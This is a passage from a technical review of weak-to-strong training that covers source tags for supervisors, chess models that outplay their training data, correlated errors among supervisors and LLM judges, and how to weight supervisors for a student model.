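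The third choice is a tag that the student never saw in training, standing for a stronger supervisor. Learning the training data perfectly doesn't determine how the student behaves under this tag, because any behaviour under it fits that data equally well.

Given the strongest supervisor's tag, a student that fits the labels perfectly copies that supervisor's errors along with its knowledge, so it also scores 80%. A student can score higher only by failing to fit some of those errors. If it repeated half of them and answered everything else correctly, it would score 90%.

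Tags could make this kind of failure more or less likely, and it would take an experiment to find out which. Without tags, the student sees contradictory labels on similar questions and can't tell which supervisor gave which, so one supervisor's peculiar mistakes look like noise. With tags, the student can link those mistakes to the supervisor who made them, which makes them easier to learn. On the other hand, the supervisors often agree when they are right, so a tagged student could learn the task from all 7,000 labels and use the tags only to predict where the supervisors differ. Only 1,000 of those labels come from the strongest supervisor, which may be too few for the student to learn that supervisor's errors well.

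### Chess models that outplay their sources

The best evidence on the untagged mixture comes from chess. Maia is a set of models that imitate human players, one for each range of ratings. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each model plays above the level of the players it imitates, and playing the 1100 version is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than facing one.

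Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this effect by training transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess, with maximum player ratings of 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model plays moves other than its most likely one. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from the distribution it learned, and none of the models exceeded its cap. At 0.001, a model almost always plays its most likely move, and the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

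The table shows how lower temperatures changed the moves of the model capped at 1000. Stockfish judged the moves.

| Temperature | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 40.0% |

The average gain of 2.15 percentage points came mostly from a few positions, some with gains of over 5 points. We would expect this if players blunder in different ways at critical moments and the vote removes the blunders.

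Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in the players' moves. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games, they found that moves varied less as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one.

This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from skill, because better players agree more often by finding the same good moves. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Both successful models ended up near 1500, which may be about the limit for a model of this size that has to track the board from a list of moves. In that case, the third model would have failed however diverse its data was.

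The experiment also differs from weak-to-strong training because its models started with no knowledge of chess, whereas a strong student has pretrained knowledge. Everything these models gained over their sources therefore came from combining those sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also did not train a model on only the best players under each cap, which would have shown whether including the weaker players' games helped.

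An untagged model may also have more information about its sources than the mixture formula assumes. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple classifier can distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 using the internal state of a chess model trained only on moves. If the early moves are bad, such a model can predict more bad moves. In weak-to-strong classification, each question is separate and has a single label, so the student has no similar clue. If the supervisors write out answers instead, the first few words may reveal which supervisor wrote them.

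#### When experts know different things

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaced chess players with artificial experts who write about fictional people and places. The student, GPT-2, couldn't have known any of the facts beforehand. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only close to 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

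Such a large gain is possible because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives. On average, twenty experts give the right answer, and the other eighty rarely agree with one another. On a yes-or-no question, the eighty wrong experts would all give the same answer and outvote the other twenty.

Abreu and colleagues also studied experts with specialties. Here the untagged student can do its own routing, but only if experts write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that beating both requires

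$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that a label for $x$ came from $a$. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

Supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments usually label whatever the experimenter gives them, so $g$ is the same for every question. The second factor is then constant, and a student that samples from the mixture can't do better than both supervisors. Voting can still help, but the number of labels a supervisor gave on a subject no longer indicates whether it knows that subject. Tags would let the experimenter supply that information at test time by choosing a tag for each subject.

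### Experiments that do use tags

The closest published experiment to tagged weak labels used sources stronger than the student. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the replies in about 6,000 of them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. A tag at the start of the user's turn, such as "GPT4 User" or "GPT3 User", identified which model wrote the replies. The researchers used the GPT-4 tag at test time for their main results. In some runs, they also gave each GPT-4 conversation ten times as much weight in training.

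The scores are average win rates against older OpenAI models on three chatbot benchmarks, with AI models as judges.

| Training data | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations, equal weights | 52.7 | 74.0 |
| All conversations, GPT-4 weighted more | 60.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8 | – |

Without tags, the equal-weight student scored between the students trained on each source alone, as expected from the mixture argument. Adding the weaker GPT-3.5 conversations to GPT-4's lowered the score by 11.8 points without tags but raised it by 9.5 points with them. When Wang and colleagues switched to the GPT-3.5 tag at test time, performance fell substantially, so the student had learned to distinguish the sources.

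This is encouraging for source tags, but the evidence has gaps. Most of the 9.5 points come from one benchmark, MT-bench, where the score rose from 33.4 to 52.8. On Vicuna-bench, the tagged student with equal weights scored 80.0, below the 84.4 of the student trained only on GPT-4's conversations. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks, so the tag may have helped partly by making the student write more like GPT-4. Nobody trained a student with shuffled tags to rule out an effect of the changed format. The best student scored 77.3, well below GPT-4's 89.3, so the experiment can't show whether a tagged student would surpass its strongest source.

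Chess models with rating tags also fall short of their strongest sources. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games, each tagged with both players' ratings. When given a tag of 2500 and always playing its most likely move, Allie performed at about 2260 against 2500-rated opponents. It matched them only when it could search through possible continuations before moving. A student can fail to fit its supervisor's good answers as well as its errors. This should matter less in weak-to-strong training, where the student is the more capable model.

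#### What weaker sources add to a tagged model

A tagged student benefits from weaker supervisors only if it can use what it learned from their labels when given the stronger tag. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single model that predicts human moves at every level from a rating tag. The researchers selected positions in which Maia-2 blundered when given low ratings but chose the best move when given high ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, from the model's internal state with about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating tag. Retraining only the final layer to choose the best move raised accuracy under the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

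So Maia-2 seems to share the same chess knowledge across ratings, with the tag determining how it uses that knowledge. This arrangement would let weak labels help a student without making its answers worse under the strongest tag. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solved under its highest rating, so their results don't show whether the weaker players' games made it better at that rating.

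Image classification provides similar but less direct evidence. In *Co-advise* (2021), a small transformer learned from two other networks and from true labels. Giving each of these three sources its own output token, instead of one shared token, raised accuracy from 83.5% to 88.0%. The evidence is less direct because the method used separate outputs instead of input tags, and because a weak-to-strong student would not have the true labels.

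### Asking for a supervisor better than any in training

A tag that merely names a supervisor can't be extended to a stronger one, since a new name means nothing to the student. The tag has to be a quantity, such as the supervisor's size or estimated accuracy. Allie's tag is a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

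An experimenter can set $k$ to 3500, which makes $\gamma$ equal to −0.2. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer Maia-3, which puts the strong end at 5000, a level only chess engines approach. A rating of 4000 then lies between the two ends, but the training data contains no human games that show how a player with that rating would play.

Reinforcement learning provides the most direct tests of such tags. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) trained models on recordings of a simulated walking robot, each tagged with its reward, and then asked for more reward than any recording had earned. On the dataset of mostly poor recordings, a simple network improved as the requested reward rose, peaked near the best reward in the data and then got much worse. A transformer stayed near its best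 performance however much reward the researchers requested.

The transformer appeared to ignore impossibly high tags. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the tag with the rest of the input so that the model couldn't ignore it, its performance also collapsed. The higher tag didn't help in either case. The simple network held up better on datasets with more good recordings, and *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) likewise finds that higher targets generally help within a reasonable range, while extreme ones can hurt. A tag slightly above the strongest supervisor's level is probably safer than one for perfect performance.

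Even ideal extrapolation can't remove errors that all the supervisors share, because it only removes errors that become rarer from one supervisor to the next.

#### Building the perfect supervisor into the model

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, avoid extrapolation by assuming a particular relationship between weak and perfect behaviour. They know who produced each recording but not how good anyone is. Their model treats demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ as a mixture of the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and random guessing among the available actions $A$:

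$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Training estimates the expertise $\rho_i(s)$ and the ideal policy together, and the model uses only the ideal policy at test time. In effect, this is like giving the model a tag for a demonstrator with an expertise of 1. For yes-or-no questions with one right answer, $\rho$ equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the supervisor's accuracy, so an 80% accurate supervisor has an expertise of 0.6. FlyingSquid estimates this same measure of reliability.

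The method beat competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings included robot control and chess endgames. Beliaev and colleagues report that the learned policy can outperform the best demonstrator. They describe it as comparable to policies trained only on high-quality demonstrations, so the weaker demonstrators apparently did little harm but may not have helped much.

This method's weak point is its assumption that errors are random. CSSLab (2020) found that its Maia chess models predict the exact move in more than a quarter of serious human blunders. If weak language models also err in predictable ways, the method could treat a common error as the ideal answer.

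### The missing experiment

A direct test of source tags would be fairly cheap. Three supervisors of clearly different sizes would label the same questions, and four copies of a strong model would train on the results:

- One student gets all the labels with their true tags.
- One gets all the labels with the tags shuffled at random.
- One gets all the labels without tags.
- One gets only the best supervisor's labels.

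The first two students get inputs in the same format, so any difference between them must come from the information in the tags. A perfect student would ignore shuffled tags, so the second and third should perform alike. Comparing the first and fourth matters most, because it shows whether the weaker supervisors' labels were worth having.

The experimenter would test the first student with the strongest supervisor's tag and with an average over tags. They would need another run with numerical tags to test a tag for an unseen, stronger supervisor. Without true labels, the experimenter could use model size to identify the strongest supervisor, but size is unreliable when the supervisors come from different model families. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, Pythia was the least accurate supervisor on science questions but the best at slot filling.

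If every supervisor labels every question, the first three students see each question three times per pass, and the fourth sees it once. Burns and colleagues found that more training tends to make students copy more errors, so the fourth student should be trained twice, once for the same number of passes as the others and once for the same number of steps. It would also help to record how many of the strongest supervisor's errors each student repeats. If the tagged student repeats more of them than the fourth student does, the tags are making those errors easier to learn.

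Plain training should come before the confidence loss, which relies on the student's prediction being a guess at the truth. When an input carries a weak supervisor's tag, the student predicts the label that supervisor would give, so rewarding confidence could reinforce the errors that the tag is meant to isolate.

Finally, the experiment should vary how many labels each supervisor provides. With the counts in the earlier example, a perfect student would score 80% with the strongest tag and 60% with shuffled tags or none. With equal counts, the gap would shrink to 1.2 points. That is about the sampling error on a test set of 2,000 questions, so an experiment that used only equal counts could easily miss a real benefit.

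## Whether more diverse supervisors help the student more

When a group of supervisors teaches well, researchers often credit its diversity. Sang and colleagues credited it both for the accuracy of their layer ensemble and for the better students of their less accurate bootstrap ensemble. The word covers at least three different things:

- Supervisors can make different mistakes from one another. Voting and averaging depend on this.
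- A supervisor can be right where the student is wrong. The student then has something to learn, even from a single supervisor.
- Supervisors can be competent in different subjects, in which case routing can help.

A group of supervisors can have one of these without the others. For example, two small models trained on similar text may make nearly all the same mistakes, yet both may have learned facts that the student has not.

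### What correlated errors cost

Suppose $m$ supervisors are equally good. Each one's soft label is off by an amount that averages zero over the questions and has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $r$ be the error correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the $m$ labels then has an error variance of

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big(m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}.$$

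With $n$ independent supervisors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of supervisors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

As $m$ grows, this number approaches $1/r$ and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 3 supervisors | 5 supervisors | 10 supervisors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
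| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Five supervisors with a correlation of 0.2 are more useful than any number of supervisors with a correlation of 0.39. So if the supervisors are equally accurate, looking for less correlated ones is often better than looking for more of them.

The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every supervisor leans towards "yes", so does the average. The formula is also misleading for specialists. Eight perfect specialists that each cover a different eighth of the questions have an error correlation of −1/7, the lowest that eight supervisors can have. Because exactly one of them is right on each question, the formula makes their effective number infinite, but a vote among them is nearly useless.

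### Five supervisors that count as two

We can apply this to the five models that supervised Qwen-7B on SciQ. If two supervisors answer yes-or-no questions with the same accuracy $p$ and make independent errors, they agree on a share $A_0 = p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of the questions. If they actually agree on a share $A$, their error correlation is

$$r = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The five supervisors had an average accuracy of 71.2%, so independent errors would make them agree on 59% of the questions. They agreed on about 75%, which gives

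$$r = \frac{0.75 - 0.59}{1 - 0.59} = 0.39, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.39} = 1.95.$$

The five supervisors are equivalent to about two independent ones. This estimate is rough because it uses an approximate agreement rate of 75% for all ten pairs, but a rate of 72% or 78% would only change it to 2.2 or 1.8.

The agreement that Cui and colleagues call low is low only compared with perfect agreement. When one of these supervisors is wrong, another is wrong on the same question about 57% of the time, instead of 29%. Because each question has only two possible answers, supervisors that are both wrong give the same answer.

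At this correlation, going from three supervisors to five raises the effective number by less than 0.3, so greater diversity probably explains little of the students' improvement.

An effective number doesn't determine accuracy on its own, because accuracy also depends on how the shared errors are spread across the questions. In one simple model, question difficulty follows a beta distribution, and the supervisors err independently at any given difficulty. A majority vote of the five would then be right about 74% of the time, compared with 85% if their errors were fully independent. An accuracy of 74% is barely better than that of the best single supervisor, which is consistent with the modest benefit of plain averaging.

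### Nine judges from seven families

The same limit applies to language models that judge answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families the same questions and measured how often they were wrong on the same ones. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest models. The study did not train a student, so it is evidence about combined labels, not about training.

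The task in two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench it is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The last three columns are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective judges | Best judge | Vote of nine | Vote if errors were independent |
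|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The vote was clearly worse than the best judge on three datasets and matched it on MNLI. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9% of the time. The vote was much less reliable than a vote of nine independent judges would have been. Choosing the best judge requires true labels, though, so the vote may still be the safer option in practice.

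Mixing model families barely helped. On MNLI, the error correlation averaged about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Having two fewer judges would account for about 0.1 of this drop. The rest came from a higher correlation among the better judges, which Kohli says tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation, to 0.46.

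Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers. On the first three datasets, the true label is the majority answer of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. If the models all read an ambiguous sentence in a reasonable but less popular way, that counts as a shared mistake. However, the correlation was highest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. Difficulty for humans also explains little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation on MNLI was only 0.06.

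Weighting the judges differently didn't make up for their lack of independence. Weighting them by measured accuracy changed the vote's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 on AlphaNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

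*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a more optimistic account of modelling the correlations. It adds terms to the label model for how pairs of judges vote together, so two judges that almost always agree can count for little more than one. This should help most when some judges are near-copies of each other and others aren't. If all the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, there is no reason to favour any of them, and the main benefit is a more realistic level of confidence.

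### Knowledge that the student lacks

Differences between the supervisor and the student are a separate matter, and here there is evidence from actual weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. $\kappa_p$ is 0 when the models agree only as often as independent ones would. For hard yes-or-no labels and equal accuracies, $\kappa_p$ equals the error correlation calculated above, so the SciQ supervisors would have a similarity of about 0.39 to one another.

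Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 tasks. For each of the 180 combinations, they measured how similar the supervisor and student were before the student trained on the weak labels, and how much the student's accuracy rose after training. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

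Much of this happens because a student that starts near chance on a task is unlike any competent supervisor and also has plenty of room to improve. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation in the students' gains.

Even this weaker relationship mostly reflects differences between tasks. On any one task, the 12 pairs had similar values of $\kappa_p$, so the result is better evidence about which tasks benefit from weak supervision than about which supervisor to choose. For the same reason, the 180 runs provide less evidence than 180 independent observations would. Goel and colleagues report p < 0.01, but if the runs are equivalent to closer to 15 independent observations, a correlation of −0.35 could easily be due to chance. They also note that they haven't established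 causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

The analysis excludes three weaker supervisors because some students became less accurate after training on their labels. On those tasks, the supervisors were less accurate than the students had been before training. Excluding them may be reasonable for studying successful training, but it removes the cases that would show when a supervisor's different knowledge stops compensating for its low accuracy.

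A second analysis provides better evidence that students learn something from the supervisor's own knowledge. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each student on true labels, and divided the test questions by whether this copy and the supervisor were right:

| Supervisor | Copy trained on true labels | Accuracy of the weakly supervised student |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | about 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
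| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 12% |

The student answered 42% of the questions in the third row correctly, although a copy of the same model got them wrong after training on true labels. Chance differences between training runs would explain only some of this, since retraining on different true labels changed about 10% of the answers. So the student gained some knowledge from its supervisor, but less than half of what was available. A second supervisor with different knowledge might add more, but the experiment used only one at a time.

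#### Better models make more similar mistakes

Finding supervisors that are both accurate and different may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues also examined 130 models from a public leaderboard on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance agreement.

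The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions, possibly because those models had learned from similar instruction data. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause. Wrong answer keys could contribute, because as models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be on questions where the key is wrong, and good models will agree with one another on those questions.

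If the trend is real, replacing weak supervisors with stronger ones makes the labels more accurate but the supervisors less diverse. An experiment that swaps one set of models for another will usually change both accuracy and diversity.

### Shared errors that the student does not copy

The effective number of supervisors describes the labels, but a student doesn't copy every error in them. Li and Cai show that, for linear students, the correlations between the supervisors' errors don't determine how well the student will do. Two small examples show why. In both, each supervisor's error is a pair of numbers, the part that the student copies and the part that it filters out.

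| Errors of the two supervisors | Correlation | Squared error of one supervisor | Squared error of their average | Squared error the student copies from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (2, −2) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 3) and (−2, 3) | 0.38 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

In the first row, the supervisors look ideally diverse, and averaging halves the error in the labels. But the student gains nothing, because it copies a squared error of 4 from the averaged labels, as it would from either supervisor alone. In the second row, the supervisors are about as correlated as the SciQ models, but averaging removes all the error that the student would have copied.

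Li and Cai also derive when one more supervisor is worth adding, assuming that the experimenter can choose the best weights. Let $s$ be the size of the error that the student copies from the current aggregate, $s_{\text{new}}$ the size of the error it would copy from the new supervisor, and $\rho$ the correlation between these two errors. The new supervisor helps only if

$$\rho < \frac{s}{s_{\text{new}}}.$$

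If the new supervisor's copied error is twice as large, it helps only when the correlation is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.39, it should get about 6% of the weight and would reduce the copied squared error by about 1%. With no correlation, it should get 20% of the weight and would reduce the copied squared error by 20%. A clearly weaker supervisor can therefore be worth including, but only if its mistakes are very different from those of the others, and even then it can do harm if it gets equal weight.

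The supervisors' disagreements alone are not enough to check this condition, because an error they all share does not show up when their labels are compared. The SciQ calculation was possible only because Cui and colleagues had measured the supervisors' accuracy against true labels.

### The lack of a controlled test

An experiment to isolate the effect of diversity would have to vary it while keeping the supervisors' accuracy and number fixed. No published weak-to-strong experiment seems to have done this, or to have combined small, medium and large versions of one model as supervisors.

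Jeon and colleagues come closest to testing with real models whether more diverse supervisors help the student more. Their image supervisors differed in random seed, architecture or training data. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent on three datasets of unfamiliar images. The last column shows results for their own method, which adjusts the weights during training.

| What differs | Number of supervisors | Average supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student, equal weights | Student, adjusted weights |
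|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 3 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| Random seed | 5 or 7 | 45.6 | 46.8 | – | 53.2 |
| Architecture | 3 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| Training data | 5 or 7 | 47.4 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 51.2 |

The last two rows have the most varied supervisors but don't show the largest gains from combining them, which suggests that greater variety doesn't help much. With equal weights, the gain over a single supervisor's student was 0.6 points for three architectures and 2.9 for three seeds. With five or seven supervisors and adjusted weights, the gain was just under 5 points for different training data and about 6.5 for different seeds.

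This is weak evidence against diversity, because too much else differed between the experiments. The supervisors' average accuracy ranges from 42.0% to 47.4%. The strong ceiling is 81.2% in the seed experiments and about 84.5% in the others, although the student is the same model. Supervisors with different training data were also each trained on only part of the full dataset.

The supervisors with different seeds could also differ from one another. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The experiment therefore compares ways of creating diversity rather than measured amounts of it. The three architectures don't clearly test the effect of model size either. SqueezeNet's designers built it to match AlexNet's accuracy with about a fiftieth of the parameters, so its size is a poor guide to its strength.

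Abreu and colleagues used simulated experts, which let them keep each expert's accuracy and the total amount of training text fixed while they increased the number of experts. The experts made mistakes independently, so adding more of them spread the wrong answers more evenly, and the student became more accurate. This supports the idea that varied errors help when a student learns from a mixture of sources. But the number of experts and the variety of errors rose together, and real models don't make independent errors. The student also had no knowledge of its own to help it resist the experts' mistakes.

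The other evidence doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either. In Zhang and colleagues' chess experiments, the players' skill changed along with their diversity. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, adding specialists also narrowed the range of subjects each one covered.

A cleaner test would need few new supervisors. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 with different seeds for one of their measurements, enough to form 1,140 groups of three. An experimenter with true labels could pick groups with nearly the same average and best accuracy but very different error correlations, then train a student on each group's labels. Replacing one supervisor in each group with a smaller model would show how much accuracy is worth giving up for more varied mistakes.

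## How to weight supervisors for a particular student

Weighting supervisors by accuracy can be a mistake if the student copies some of their errors and filters out others. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai work out what the weights should be and how many true labels it takes to find them. Their theory extends an earlier result about a single supervisor.

### What the student leaves out

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a lower limit on how much a student improves on its supervisor. They measure error as an average squared difference. The student is typically a frozen pretrained model with a trainable last layer, and training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels. They also assume that some setting of that last layer would give exactly the true answers. Then

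$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student still differs from the labels by 3 after training, the student's error is at most 2.

The proof represents every possible way of answering the questions as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The student can reach only some of these points. They form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Training picks the reachable point closest to the supervisor. From there, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth,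 so it wouldn't be at the closest point. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem. With an unrestricted linear last layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

If the student can represent the truth, any part of the weak labels it fails to fit is error, and leaving that part out only makes the student more accurate. If the student can represent the truth only approximately, or is trained on a limited number of weak labels, the bound has extra terms. One of them shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels.

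*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives an example of how a strong student can filter out a weak supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor identifies a car's brand from its overall design, while the student can use the logo. The supervisor's mistakes depend on details of the design that are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out as the number of labels grows.

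Charikar and colleagues tested their formula on artificial data, properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews of public services, and the gain was usually close to the misfit. They also suggest choosing among several supervisors by training a student on each and keeping the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. With eight supervisors, this rule picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets, and both times that student had been trained on the largest supervisor's labels. On the third dataset, the rule picked a student with an error of 5.00, compared with 4.78 for the largest supervisor's student and 3.84 for the best student. The rule also requires true labels to measure the supervisors' errors, and anyone who has true labels could measure the students' errors directly.

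### Weights for the labels and weights for the student

Li and Cai assume a student that is linear in its labels, so that training on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels gives the same weighted average of the students that each would have produced alone. Let $e_j(x)$ be supervisor $j$'s error on example $x$, and let $p_j(x)$ be the part of it that the student can represent and therefore inherits. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The most accurate combined labels come from choosing the weights that minimise

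$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \Big(\sum_j w_j\, e_j(x)\Big)^2,$$

which is a standard method for combining forecasts. The best student comes from minimising

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \Big(\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)\Big)^2.$$

If the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, the first formula weights each supervisor in inverse proportion to its squared error. If the inherited parts of those errors are uncorrelated, the second formula weights each supervisor in inverse proportion to its inherited squared error.

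Suppose the student filters out 4 units of supervisor 1's squared error and inherits 0.25. Supervisor 2 has a squared error of 1, and the student inherits all of it.

| Choice of weights | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Error of the combined labels | Error the student inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate labels | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Supervisor 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
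| Best student | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.76 | 0.20 |
| Supervisor 1 only | 1 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.25 |

The labels that produce the best student have more than three times the error of the most accurate labels, but the student inherits less than a third as much error from them. Even equal weights produce a better student than the weights that make the labels most accurate. Supervisor 1 is also the better teacher on its own, although its error is more than four times the other supervisor's. So "a student taught by the best single supervisor" can be too weak a baseline if the experimenter picks that supervisor by accuracy.

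The gap can be much larger than in this example. If supervisor 1's filtered error were 100 and its inherited error 0.01, weighting by accuracy would almost ignore it, and the student would inherit about 0.98 instead of 0.01. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the student's two inherited errors has no upper limit. But this ratio leaves out the error the student would have even with true labels. If that error were 10, the student's total would be 10.98 instead of 10.01, and the choice of weights would matter much less.

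#### Why the biggest gain is the wrong target

Charikar and colleagues suggested that combining several weak models might give a gain close to the sum of their misfits. Li and Cai's formulas rule this out for weighted averages of labels, if gain is defined as the student's improvement over the combined labels. When no weight is negative, the largest gain always comes from using a single supervisor, because averaging can only reduce the error that the student filters out.

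The single supervisor that offers the largest gain can still be a worse choice than a mixture. Suppose one supervisor has an inherited error of 10 and a filtered error of 11, and another has 0.1 and 1. The first offers the larger gain but leaves the student with an error of 10, while the best mixture leaves it with about 0.1. Choosing weights by each student's PGR over its own supervisor, as Cui and colleagues may have done for slot filling, can lead to the same mistake.

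#### When a worse supervisor deserves a negative weight

The formulas also allow negative weights, which could matter when supervisors clearly differ in strength. If a small model's inherited errors are exactly twice those of a larger model, weights of 2 on the larger model and −1 on the small one cancel the errors completely. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9 instead of 1, the best weights are 1.57 and −0.57, which reduce the inherited squared error from 1 with the larger model alone to 0.54. The weaker supervisor helps here because its labels help reveal the direction of the stronger one's errors, although it would be useless or harmful with a positive weight.

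This is hard to apply to classification. If the larger model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the smaller one gives it 0.2, the combined label is 1.30, which isn't a probability. A student can still be trained on such a target with squared error, but it isn't a valid soft label for cross-entropy.

#### Partial filtering

Many students don't split errors so cleanly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear student that learns from one supervisor by gradient descent. The student inherits the supervisor's error in the directions it has had time to learn and reduces that error in the others.

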